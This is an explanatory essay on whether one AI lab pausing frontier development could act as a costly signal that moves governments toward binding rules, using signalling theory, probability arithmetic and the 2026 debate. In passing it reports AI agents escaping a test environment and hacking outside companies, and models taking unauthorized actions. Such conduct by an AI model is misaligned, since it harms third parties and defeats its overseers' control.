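# A unilateral AI development pause as a costly signal to governments and the public

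## What a unilateral pause is and why it might achieve nothing

A unilateral pause in AI development is a decision by one company to stop training more capable AI models, whatever its competitors do. Only a pause by a frontier lab, which trains models at or near the highest capability reached, could have much effect. In late 2026 the frontier labs include Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with Chinese developers some months behind. Senior people at several of these labs warn publicly that humans could lose control of AI, but none of the labs has fully and indefinitely stopped building it.

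The usual objection to a unilateral pause is that it would achieve nothing, because somebody else would build the same thing a little later. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, says that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is". Others reply that a company that gives up money and its lead shows that it believes its own warnings, and that this might persuade governments to make rules for every lab.

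### Where a lab can stop

A frontier model goes through four stages, and a lab can halt at any of them. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. Later training shapes the pretrained model through methods such as fine-tuning (more training on chosen examples) or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outcomes. The lab's own staff then use the model, and finally the lab releases it to the public.

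Internal use counts as a separate stage because labs now use AI to build AI. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. A lab can keep a model from the public and still use it to build a stronger one, so withholding a release limits AI development less than it appears to.

Labs paused in limited ways at several of these points in 2026. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, which did not affect the models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It also began waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, a pause at the internal-use stage (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). OpenAI paused model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked into at least two outside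 companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

### Four kinds of pause

People use the word "pause" for quite different things:

- In a unilateral pause, one lab halts the training of more capable models and the others do as they please. The only example is invented: *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*, a post of April 2026 that imagines Anthropic doing it.
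- A conditional pause is a promise to halt if something else happens first. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.
- In a coordinated pause, several labs stop together on shared terms. An open letter of 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all labs for six months of this and got none.
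- A partial pause has a limit in time or scope, like Anthropic's six-week delay.

Anthropic made that last decision by itself, so the delay was also unilateral in the everyday sense. But it came with a restart date, and a lab that plans to resume in January risks far less than one that stops indefinitely. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be safe to build. How people react to a six-week delay is therefore only indirect evidence of how they would react to a full halt.

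*Coordinated pausing*, published by Alaga and Schuett in September 2023, is the most developed plan for a coordinated pause. It proposed that labs test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons. When a model failed, its developer would stop training it and stop work on similar models. Other developers would learn of the failure and do the same. Researchers would then analyse the capability and add safeguards, and work would resume only once the model met agreed safety thresholds. Labs would also restrict customers' access to similar models already in use, and withhold related research so that nobody could copy the capability. Alaga and Schuett did not define what counts as failing a test. They thought this was among the hardest parts of the design, because a low threshold for failure would trigger a very intrusive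 measure too often, while a high one would let dangerous models through.

There are four proposed versions of a coordinated pause. In the loosest, each lab decides for itself whether to pause, and public pressure enforces the pause. In the second, the labs sign an agreement, and in the third, they submit to a common auditor whose findings trigger the pause. The fourth makes testing and pausing a legal duty. The choice among them depends a good deal on American competition law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts ordinarily condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output, whatever its purpose, and a joint pause looks much like one. The auditor version is easier to defend, and a statute would largely remove the problem. A private pact would need firm commitments, verification and penalties for defectors to work, but these would also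 prove its existence to a court.

A coordinated pause is hard to verify. Anthropic wants labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others, but concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A single lab could stop tomorrow without a treaty or inspectors, and with little antitrust risk because it would have no agreement with other labs.

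The loosest version of the 2023 scheme is also close to the signalling argument, since one lab stops first and the others follow because the public expects them to. Alaga and Schuett suggested that even developers who ran no tests might face significant pressure to do the same once it became widely known that others had found something dangerous and paused.

### The replaceability argument

The case against stopping alone has three premises and a conclusion.

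1. Rivals are close behind the lab that stops.
2. The rivals will not stop.
3. The rivals are no more careful than the lab that stops.
4. So the danger does not fall. If the rivals are less careful, it rises.

The first premise is well supported. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (passage reposted on the discussion forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On those figures, a pause by the leading lab delays frontier progress by a few months, and a pause by the second-place lab may not delay it at all.

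There is a great deal of testimony for the second premise. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, according to Fortune (2026). The statement, reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone loses out. The response to the 2023 open letter fits this description. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but as Felstead points out, no lab paused.

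This testimony shows that no lab wants to stop first, but it doesn't show that the others would continue after one had already stopped at great sacrifice. The premise depends on that, and no lab has tested it. Rivals that refuse to stop might also still slow down. Amodei himself grants that a leading company accelerates the field by being ahead, so its departure could slow the race somewhat even if no other lab changed its mind.

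The third premise is the hardest to judge from outside. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, relies on a stronger form of it. The policy argues that if a careful developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Felstead notes that every lab may believe itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. They cannot all be right, and a lab that was wrong would make the world safer by stopping.

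The conclusion depends heavily on the premises. The same policy dropped an older pledge to pause regardless of rivals in its February 2026 version, but its appendix commits Anthropic to delays in two cases where a premise fails. The first premise is false if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it. In that case, Anthropic undertakes to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The third premise loses its force if all the competitors with such models can show strong safety measures. Anthropic then undertakes to delay until its own measures are at least as good.

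A commenter under StanislavKrym's post put rough numbers on the argument. If the chance of a good outcome is about 80% when the careful lab builds advanced AI quickly and 60% when anyone else does, then stopping alone lowers that chance by 20 percentage points. But this is true only if the careful lab would otherwise be certain to get there first. If three evenly matched labs are racing, it has a one in three chance of winning, so the chance of a good outcome if it carries on is a third of 80% plus two thirds of 60%, or about 67%. Stopping would still lower the chance, but only by about seven points, if nothing else changes.

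### The signalling argument as a chain

People who favour the pause as a signal can accept most of this, including that rivals are close, are no more careful, and would continue if nothing else changed. They dispute the second premise because they think something else would change. A rival that doesn't want to stop may still have to if the law requires it.

The two sides disagree about whether a lone pause could start a wider deliberative process. In Anthropic's June essay, Favaro and Clark say that a lone pause "would not create the wider deliberative process that is currently missing", but they don't argue for this claim. If they are right, the replaceability argument succeeds, but if a lone pause could start such a process, the argument leaves out the pause's main effect.

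For the pause to work in this way, four things have to happen in order:

1. The audience, meaning governments and the public, sees that the pause is costly to the lab.
2. It concludes that the danger is serious.
3. That belief creates demand for rules.
4. The rules bind the rivals.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. Within hours of the news of Anthropic's delay, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post cast doubt on the first link, wondering whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up little by delaying. The second link fails if people recognize the sacrifice but attribute it to a motive other than fear of the technology. The third fails if people are frightened but don't press for anything in particular.

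The fourth link is harder to achieve than it looks. In September 2026 Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety that provides for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the commitments were voluntary, and Washington was considering whether to give them legal force. Until it does, a signatory can withdraw. An American statute would not by itself stop a developer in China, so stopping some rivals would also require an agreement between governments.

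The plan is less likely to work than any one of its four steps. If each step has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so the plan fails about three times in four even though every step is likely. A single unlikely step can lower the odds further, even when the others are stronger. With three steps at 90% and one at 20%, the chance is about 15%.

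The multiplication treats the links as independent, giving each a 70% chance regardless of why the earlier ones held. In practice they share causes. A recent AI accident, or a government that already trusts the lab, would make every link more likely to hold. Suppose the political climate is equally likely to be receptive, with each link at 90%, or hostile, with each at 50%. The average link is still 70%, but the chain holds 66% of the time in the first climate and 6% in the second, for an average of 36%. Dependence can also lower the chain's chance of holding, if the alarm that persuades a government of the danger also makes it more eager to control the technology itself.

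The chain also leaves out the direct route in the 2023 scheme, where rivals give in to public pressure without any law. It treats success as all or nothing, although rules may bind some rivals and not others. It also doesn't account for rules that might arrive without any pause, in which case only the difference the pause made should count as its effect.

The rough figure still helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose, as the commenter did, that the chance of a good outcome is 80% if the lab wins the race and 60% if another lab does. Suppose also that binding rules would raise that chance to 95%, and would not come about unless the lab paused. If pausing has a 24% chance of bringing about the rules, the chance of a good outcome is about 68%. That is slightly better than the 67% from staying in an even three-way race, and much worse than the 80% if the lab were sure to win. The inputs are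 invented, but they illustrate how a modest chance of moving governments can justify a pause for a lab that doubts it will finish first, and not for one that is confident of winning.

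## How a costly act can carry information

Signalling theory, a branch of economics, covers the first two links of the chain, from a lab's visible sacrifice to a belief that AI is dangerous. It studies cases where one side has information that the other wants, and has reasons to misreport it. A frontier lab that warns about its own products is in that position, because outsiders can't see most of what its staff have seen and can think of several reasons why it might exaggerate.

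### Spence's job market

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models employers who would pay more for able workers but can't tell which applicants are able. In this model, workers learn nothing useful from education. It can still raise their wages because able people find studying easier, so education can signal ability.

Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and any other worker 1, and a year of study costs an able person 0.5 and anyone else 1. Employers pay 2 to applicants with at least *y* years of education and 1 to the rest. Studying for *y* years raises pay by 1, which is worth it for an able person if *y* is below 2, and for anyone else only if *y* is below 1. If employers require between one and two years, only able people study, and employers are right to take the diploma as proof of ability. Any requirement in that range works, so the model has infinitely many such outcomes,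 as LSE's lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009) point out. Requiring 1.9 years conveys the same information as requiring 1.1 but wastes more effort.

Economists call this outcome separation, because the two types of sender act differently and the audience can tell them apart. When both types do the same thing, the audience learns nothing. The general condition for separation is that the act must pay for the sincere sender and not for the pretender:

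- sincere sender: benefit of being believed > cost of the act
- pretender: benefit of being believed < cost of the act

In Spence's model, job applicants all want the same higher wage, but some find studying harder than others do. Labs that pause would differ mainly in what they hope to gain. A sincere lab and a pretender would lose about the same revenue, but the sincere lab wants rules because it expects them to reduce a danger it believes in, whereas the pretender wants admiration, customers or an advantage over competitors.

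In an invented example, a full halt costs either lab $10 billion. Being believed is worth $15 billion to the sincere lab and $4 billion to the pretender. Only the sincere lab halts, so the halt is informative, as would be any sacrifice between $4 billion and $15 billion. A short delay costing $1 billion would not be informative, since both labs would pay that. But if the pretender expects rules that shut out its competitors, and values them at $20 billion, it would match whatever the sincere lab was willing to pay, and no sacrifice would separate the two.

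In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that simply spending money would not work, because an aggressive government has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one. It would avoid a preventive war and could then dominate everyone. A lab has the same problem only if an insincere lab would gain more from being believed than a sincere one, which is roughly what people suspect when they call a pause a bid for protective rules.

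### What a lab can convey by talking

Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, define cheap talk as plain conversation that binds nobody and has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that such talk can still convey some information. In their model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver who acts on it, and the sender in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies.

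In a standard example, the true danger is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and a government wants the strictness of its rules to match it. The lab knows the danger but wants rules 10 points stricter than it warrants. If the lab named an exact figure, it would add 10, and the government, expecting this, would not believe it. But the lab can credibly say "below 30" or "above 30". The government then sets the strictness at the midpoint of that range, 15 or 65. If the danger is exactly 30, the lab would like rules at 40, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. At any other level of danger, it does better with the honest message. The government learns something this way, but it cannot tell a danger of 35 from one of 95. If the lab wanted rules 25 points too strict, the government could learn nothing from its messages.

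How much a sender can convey through talk alone depends on how far its interests overlap with the receiver's. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), the sender can reveal everything if their interests are identical and nothing if they are directly opposed. Labs and governments fall somewhere in between, because both want to avoid a catastrophe but they differ over who should bear the burden of rules. A lab's warnings can therefore carry some information about the danger, but they are unlikely to settle how large it is.

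A lab may also be able to convince outsiders without pausing development, by letting them check its test results. This is close to verifiable disclosure, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts with cheap talk. In verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold evidence but can't lie.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) brought costly signals into the study of international relations. A leader who wants other states to believe a threat can sink costs, by paying at once for something like mobilizing troops, and can't recover them whatever happens next. Or the leader can tie hands, for instance by making a public threat that voters would punish the leader for abandoning. With this second signal, the leader suffers only after backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average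 by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon found it puzzling that the model's reasoning against bluffing doesn't hold in every real case.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noted that these two signals differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on the sender's later conduct. Combining the two distinctions gives two more kinds of signal. Installment costs come later, whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's soil. Reducible costs come first, but the sender recovers part of them by keeping its word. For example, a state that builds bomb shelters to show that it will fight gets some use out of them if it does.

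A lab's options fit this scheme fairly well.

| What the lab does | When it pays | Kind of signal | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts training and loses revenue and its lead | Throughout the halt | Sunk cost for the time already past, installment cost for the rest | It can resume |
| Moves researchers from capability work to safety work | Mostly at once | Sunk cost, usually small | It can move them back |
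| Pledges publicly to stay stopped | Only if it resumes | Tied hands | The public may not care |
| Signs a contract that penalizes it for resuming | Only if it resumes | Tied hands | The parties can renegotiate |
| Puts money in escrow and gets it back for keeping its word | At once | Reducible cost | The sum may be too small |
| Lets in outside inspectors | At once and throughout | Installment cost that also ties hands, since they would notice cheating | They may confirm only that the lab has stopped |

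Real signals usually combine more than one mechanism, as Quek says. Slantchev, another political scientist, makes the same point about military moves, which both sink costs and tie hands.

An open-ended halt is mostly an installment cost, so the lab has lost almost nothing on the first day. The audience has to judge whether the lab will go on losing money, when it can end the halt whenever it likes. The signal gets stronger the longer the halt lasts, but rivals are free to train while a government waits for it to become convincing.

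Tying hands is the better option for a lab that means what it says, because a penalty it never expects to incur can be much larger than any revenue it could afford to lose. The drawback resembles the greater risk of war that Fearon describes. A lab that has bound itself can't easily resume if it learns that AI is safer than it feared, or that a reckless competitor is about to take the lead. The commitment also has to be binding. If a lab can rewrite its promise, the promise is only as strong as the public's willingness to punish the change. Anthropic tried to tie its own hands by pledging to pause regardless of rivals, but later dropped the pledge.

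Signals can also go out of date. Standard models assume that the sender's hidden character is fixed, but it can change when a government replaces its personnel or people change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A lab can also replace its chief executive or take on new investors, and the revenue it gave up last year is evidence only of what the people then in charge believed.

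Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) brought the four kinds of signal into the AI debate with *Decoding Intentions*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They classed public commitments to test AI models as tied hands, spending on test facilities as a sunk cost, continuing verification as an installment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. One of their case studies compared OpenAI, on whose board Toner sat at the time, with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a system card, a document on a model's risks, alongside GPT-4, but they judged that the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it as a sign of caution. They took a more favorable view of Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. This delay was a partial pause at the release stage, and it gave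 people a reason to think that Anthropic was careful, but not necessarily that AI is dangerous.

### How far a pause should move an audience

How strongly a pause indicates danger depends on how often a lab would pause without having seen anything alarming. Suppose an audience thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has strong private evidence of danger. Suppose also that a lab with such evidence pauses half the time, and a lab without it pauses 5% of the time. Of 1,000 such labs, 200 have the evidence and 100 of those pause. The other 800 lack it and 40 of those pause. So 100 of the 140 labs that pause have the evidence, and an audience that sees a lab pause should raise its estimate from 20% to about 71%.

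If pausing costs little or is even profitable, labs without the evidence might pause 40% of the time. Then 320 of them pause alongside the same 100 labs that have the evidence, and the estimated chance that a pausing lab has it rises only to about 24%.

Bayes' rule, the formula behind both results, is simplest in odds:

odds after the pause = odds before × (rate of pausing with evidence ÷ rate of pausing without it)

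The odds start at 1 to 4. A pause multiplies them by 10 in the first case and by 1.25 in the second. The money lost doesn't appear in the formula and matters only because it deters labs that have no evidence from pausing. Even a huge loss is therefore no evidence if the lab would have taken it anyway.

A lab's decision to keep training is also informative. With the first set of rates, 100 labs that have the evidence keep training and so do 760 that lack it, so the audience should lower its estimate that such a lab has the evidence from 20% to about 12%. This weakens the signal from a lone pause, because the other labs are still training. If three labs either all have the evidence or all lack it, and each decides independently, then one pause and two refusals should bring the audience's estimate to about 41%, compared with 71% for the pause considered alone. The refusals count for less if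 only the pausing lab could have seen the evidence, or if the others would have kept training regardless.

These rates can change. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists questions to ask about any such signal, including how easily someone could fake it and how perverse incentives change its meaning. If the first lab to pause wins praise and customers, labs with nothing to report will be tempted to copy it, and the 5% rate will rise towards 40%. On this reasoning, the first costly pause will be the most informative.

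### Sincere but mistaken

Spence's workers know how able they are, but a lab has only an estimate of how dangerous AI is. A sacrifice can at most prove that the lab holds that estimate honestly. Much of the writing on credible signals in AI doesn't address this difference because it has another aim. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, for example, Brundage wants developers to be able to show that they are not a significant danger to others. A pausing lab has to convince people that there is a danger, and a reputation for honesty doesn't do that by itself.

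Suppose the audience is certain that the lab is sincere and thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. Suppose also that labs come to believe in the danger in 60% of the worlds where it is real and 30% of the worlds where it isn't, perhaps because some were founded by people who already feared AI. The belief is then only twice as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. Out of 1,000 worlds, the lab believes in the danger in 360, and the danger is real in 120 of those, so the audience's estimate rises from 20% to about 33%.

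That is the ceiling for any pause at these rates. In practice, the audience must also infer whether the lab believes in the danger. If labs that believe in it pause half the time and other labs 5% of the time, a pause happens in 32% of dangerous worlds and 18.5% of safe ones. Seeing a pause then raises the audience's estimate to about 30%. If the other labs pause 40% of the time, the estimate barely rises, to about 21%. Making the pause costly therefore adds about nine points, and perfect proof of sincerity would add only three more. Better judgement by the labs would add far more than either. If they came to believe in the danger in only 5% of safe worlds, the same proof of sincerity would raise the estimate to 75%.

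I think that past a certain point the lab gains little by making a bigger sacrifice, and more by showing why it believes what it does.

### More than one motive

The 5% in the first example covers every other reason a lab might stop. The lab may be short of money or computing power, afraid of lawsuits, or between training runs, as the LessWrong commenter suspected of Anthropic. Outsiders often learn of these reasons later, and each discovery weakens the signal.

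Suppose a lab in financial trouble pauses 70% of the time when it has evidence of danger and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Someone who learns that the pausing lab was in trouble should lower their estimate of the chance that it has such evidence from about 71% to about 30%. Financial trouble could explain the pause even if the lab had no evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that the lab was lying.

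Companies usually have several motives, which makes it hard for a sincere lab to show that it is worried. If its pause is also good for business, a lab that only pretended to be worried would pause too, so the audience learns little, however frightened the staff are. A sincere lab can strengthen the signal by pausing when its finances are strong and its models are selling well.

### Recent models of labs that stop

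Economists published several formal models of AI races in 2026, and three of them are relevant to a pause by a single firm. In all three the firms already know how risky development is, so a firm that stops can't change anyone's estimate of the danger. It affects its rivals by changing their incentives.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop for good. When the risk of disaster is high relative to the profit from continuing, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they learn this too slowly, both may race until disaster comes. In a second version of the model, each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or would never stop, so stopping carries information about the firm that stops. In the paper's numerical illustration of this version,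 stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. If stopping is seen immediately, a firm does better to stop first than to race forever as long as it believes there is at least a 5% chance that its rival is rational. Below 5%, neither firm ever stops.

Their second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms pause and resume, which is closer to what labs have done. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts.

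Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about a lab acting alone. In Gan's illustrative baseline, three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 4% if one rule slowed them all. When only one lab slows to the pace the rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls by less than it would under the rule.

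## The case for one lab stopping first

People who want a careful lab to stop first expect a better response from its rivals than Gan's model predicts, because they think a halt would change what rivals and governments believe. A June 2026 LessWrong post, written in response to the Anthropic essay of the same month, proposes that Anthropic pause all work on making its models more capable. The pause would last about three months, and Anthropic would move all its resources to safety research in a way outsiders could verify. Anthropic would also state publicly that somebody might now build an uncontrollable AI by accident, and would ask other labs to pause too and help improve safety techniques.

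This pause is partial because it has a time limit, but it is much broader than Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining. The proposal describes its claims about the effects as highly speculative. It argues more firmly that pausing is the only ethical option for a company that acknowledges a danger this large.

### Reasons for a three-month halt

The proposal argues that a pause would put OpenAI and Google DeepMind under enormous pressure to follow. It argues that Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are less likely to follow, but couldn't gain much ground in three months. Commenters agreed about xAI, which was leasing computing power to competitors, a sign that it may not have had a good use for it. But Amodei's figures suggest that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose its place during a three-month pause if OpenAI carried on.

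Even so, a short halt risks much less than an indefinite one. In the even three-way race described earlier, the chance of a good outcome was about 67% if the careful lab kept going. If a failed three-month halt cuts that lab's chance of winning from a third to a quarter, the chance of a good outcome falls to 65%, compared with 60% after a failed indefinite halt. Suppose that success in either case brings binding rules and a 95% chance of a good outcome. The short halt is then worth trying if its chance of success is above about 6%, while the indefinite halt needs a chance above 19%. These inputs are invented, and the short halt may well be less likely to succeed, because a smaller sacrifice is weaker evidence of what the lab believes.

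The proposal also doubts that a halt would ruin Anthropic. The company refused a Pentagon demand to accept any legal use of Claude, and this seems to have helped its business more than it hurt. A pause might likewise persuade some investors that Anthropic is serious. One commenter replied that it would have been fairly easy to foresee that the Pentagon dispute wouldn't hurt revenue, but much harder to see how halting all model improvement wouldn't. The commenter's argument is stronger, because Anthropic's customers could still expect better models during the dispute, whereas during a halt they would see competitors' models overtake Claude. Arguing that a pause might help the business also weakens the case for it as a signal, which depends on the pause being costly.

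Another reason, raised in the discussion under the proposal, is that which lab leads may not affect whether alignment gets solved. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. If solving it only takes a sufficiently capable AI, whichever lab leads will solve it, because even a reckless company doesn't want to lose control of its own product. If alignment is very hard, every lab will fail, and it doesn't matter which one fails first.

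This leaves out the cases in between, where a careful lab succeeds and a careless one doesn't. Suppose any lab has a 95% chance of a good outcome if alignment is easy and 5% if it is very hard, but in the middle case a careful lab has an 80% chance and the others have 40%. If the three cases are equally likely, the careful lab winning the race raises the chance of a good outcome by about 13 percentage points. If the middle case is only 10% likely, the gain is four points. The proposal's defender found it highly implausible that Anthropic would solve alignment in time and nobody else could. Anyone who agrees has little reason to keep a careful lab in the race.

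### What rivals have promised

The hope that other labs would follow rests on the proposal's claim that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they would stop if the others did, but their actual words promise less. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). A halt by Anthropic alone wouldn't meet that condition. Hassabis had earlier refused to sign the 2023 open letter because he thought a pause was no use unless the whole world joined, including China. In July 2026, according to Semafor, he proposed that labs share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch and coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. Under that proposal, labs would slow down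 in response to evidence of danger, not a competitor's decision to stop.

In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down and that he wanted rival labs to do the same, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement could be hard to reach. When Amodei called for a slowdown that month, Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted only "Dario is right", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Altman also hinted at a joint safety plan in an interview that Oreskovic (2026) described in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. But three days later he wrote that pacing does not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026).

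In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another lab that is closer to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work. But a lab that had halted its training would no longer be getting closer.

The labs' conduct is better evidence than these remarks. In August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work after finding that its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had refused to slow down days earlier because it considered its existing safeguards good enough. By early September, both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models. Yet OpenAI had already begun training a significantly more powerful model than Astra on August 28, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher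 resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Pauses that narrow put little pressure on anyone. By contrast, when Anthropic promised independent evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI said within about a day that it would match the offer. Rivals evidently copy each other quickly when a step requires little sacrifice, but no lab has yet made a large enough sacrifice to show whether rivals would copy that too.

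Activists have tried to obtain firmer promises. In March 2026, Stop the AI Race, a campaign organized by Michaël Trazzi, marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco and asked each chief executive whether the company would stop developing new frontier models if every other major lab credibly did the same. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, expected about 140 marchers and listed Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the coalition. For a second march in July, Trazzi announced 13 groups and a demand that now also required China to stop. The campaign group PauseAI (2026) marched in London in February with more than 300 people to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause as a first step towards binding international regulation.

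All these groups want the race to end, but their demands don't require any lab to stop first. The marchers in San Francisco asked for a conditional pause, and those in London asked for a public statement.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, disputes that it is easier to get a company to promise to stop if others do than to get it to actually stop. A lab that has made such a promise must first decide whether the others have stopped, using ambiguous evidence and guesses about their strategy. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that companies don't tend to act on evidence of that kind. A lab that stops by itself can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, and adapt the definition later if others want to join.

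### The belief that nobody can stop

A halt might also persuade people that a pause is possible, whatever the lab knows about AI. PauseAI's essay *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* calls "a pause is impossible" a self-fulfilling belief, because people convinced that the race can't stop don't try to stop it. A lab that stopped would be a counterexample, at least to the claim that competition leaves companies no choice.

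Some lab employees say AI companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible rivals. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" and think no rival would be as responsible. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, Nolan reports.

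In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said this fear felt at times like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pressing on. If he is right, labs overestimate what they would lose by stopping. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he saw limited evidence, but he left two months before any of his shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that private companies shouldn't be deciding by themselves whether to develop such systems, which is not quite the same as saying Anthropic should stop alone.

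Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the lab leaders who signed the July letter asking Washington for ways to slow AI down, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). He was accusing them of bad faith, but people who favor a unilateral pause would say that a lab should do what he described.

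### An indefinite halt, in fiction

The fullest account of what might follow an indefinite halt is a fictional news report, *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* (Ruby, 2026), posted on April 1. In it, Anthropic stops training new Claude models without naming a date for resuming, but keeps selling its existing products. The reactions are also invented, including the statements attributed to real people.

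In the story, AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion of market value in two days, including about $230 billion for Nvidia. Anthropic itself loses between $150 billion and $250 billion and shelves its plan to go public. In Congress, a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers gains three sponsors in the Senate and five in the House. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea jointly call for emergency negotiations on a binding international framework. China's foreign ministry expresses "deep concern" and asks for more cooperation through the United Nations, though the narrator concedes that China might do this whether or not it intended to slow down.

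Even in this favorable version, no rival lab stops. Altman praises Anthropic and invites its staff to apply for jobs, Google DeepMind asks to hear more about the risks, and Musk makes a joke. The first hope in the June proposal is that other labs will follow, but the April story depends on governments, and it ends after they start demanding rules but before they make any.

Ruby was answering the claim that a lone pause would achieve nothing, not predicting that it would turn out well. In the comments, Ruby later said that the reaction in the story was implausibly fast, especially the joint statement by five countries, and that it was implausible for so many things to happen together, though one or a few of them might have been believable. Ruby also put the chance of adequate legislation below 50%, even if a pause led to a serious worldwide effort to legislate.

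Several readers didn't believe governments would respond so warmly to a company that published so little evidence, and one said that would take a "smoking gun". Thomas Kwa, another commenter, expected Anthropic's safety research to collapse once the company could no longer afford computing power, and thought China mainly wanted relief from American export controls. Ruby replied that research on existing models probably costs far less than training new ones, but guessed that Anthropic could continue this way for 6 to 12 months at most, which is very little time to pass a law, let alone negotiate a treaty.

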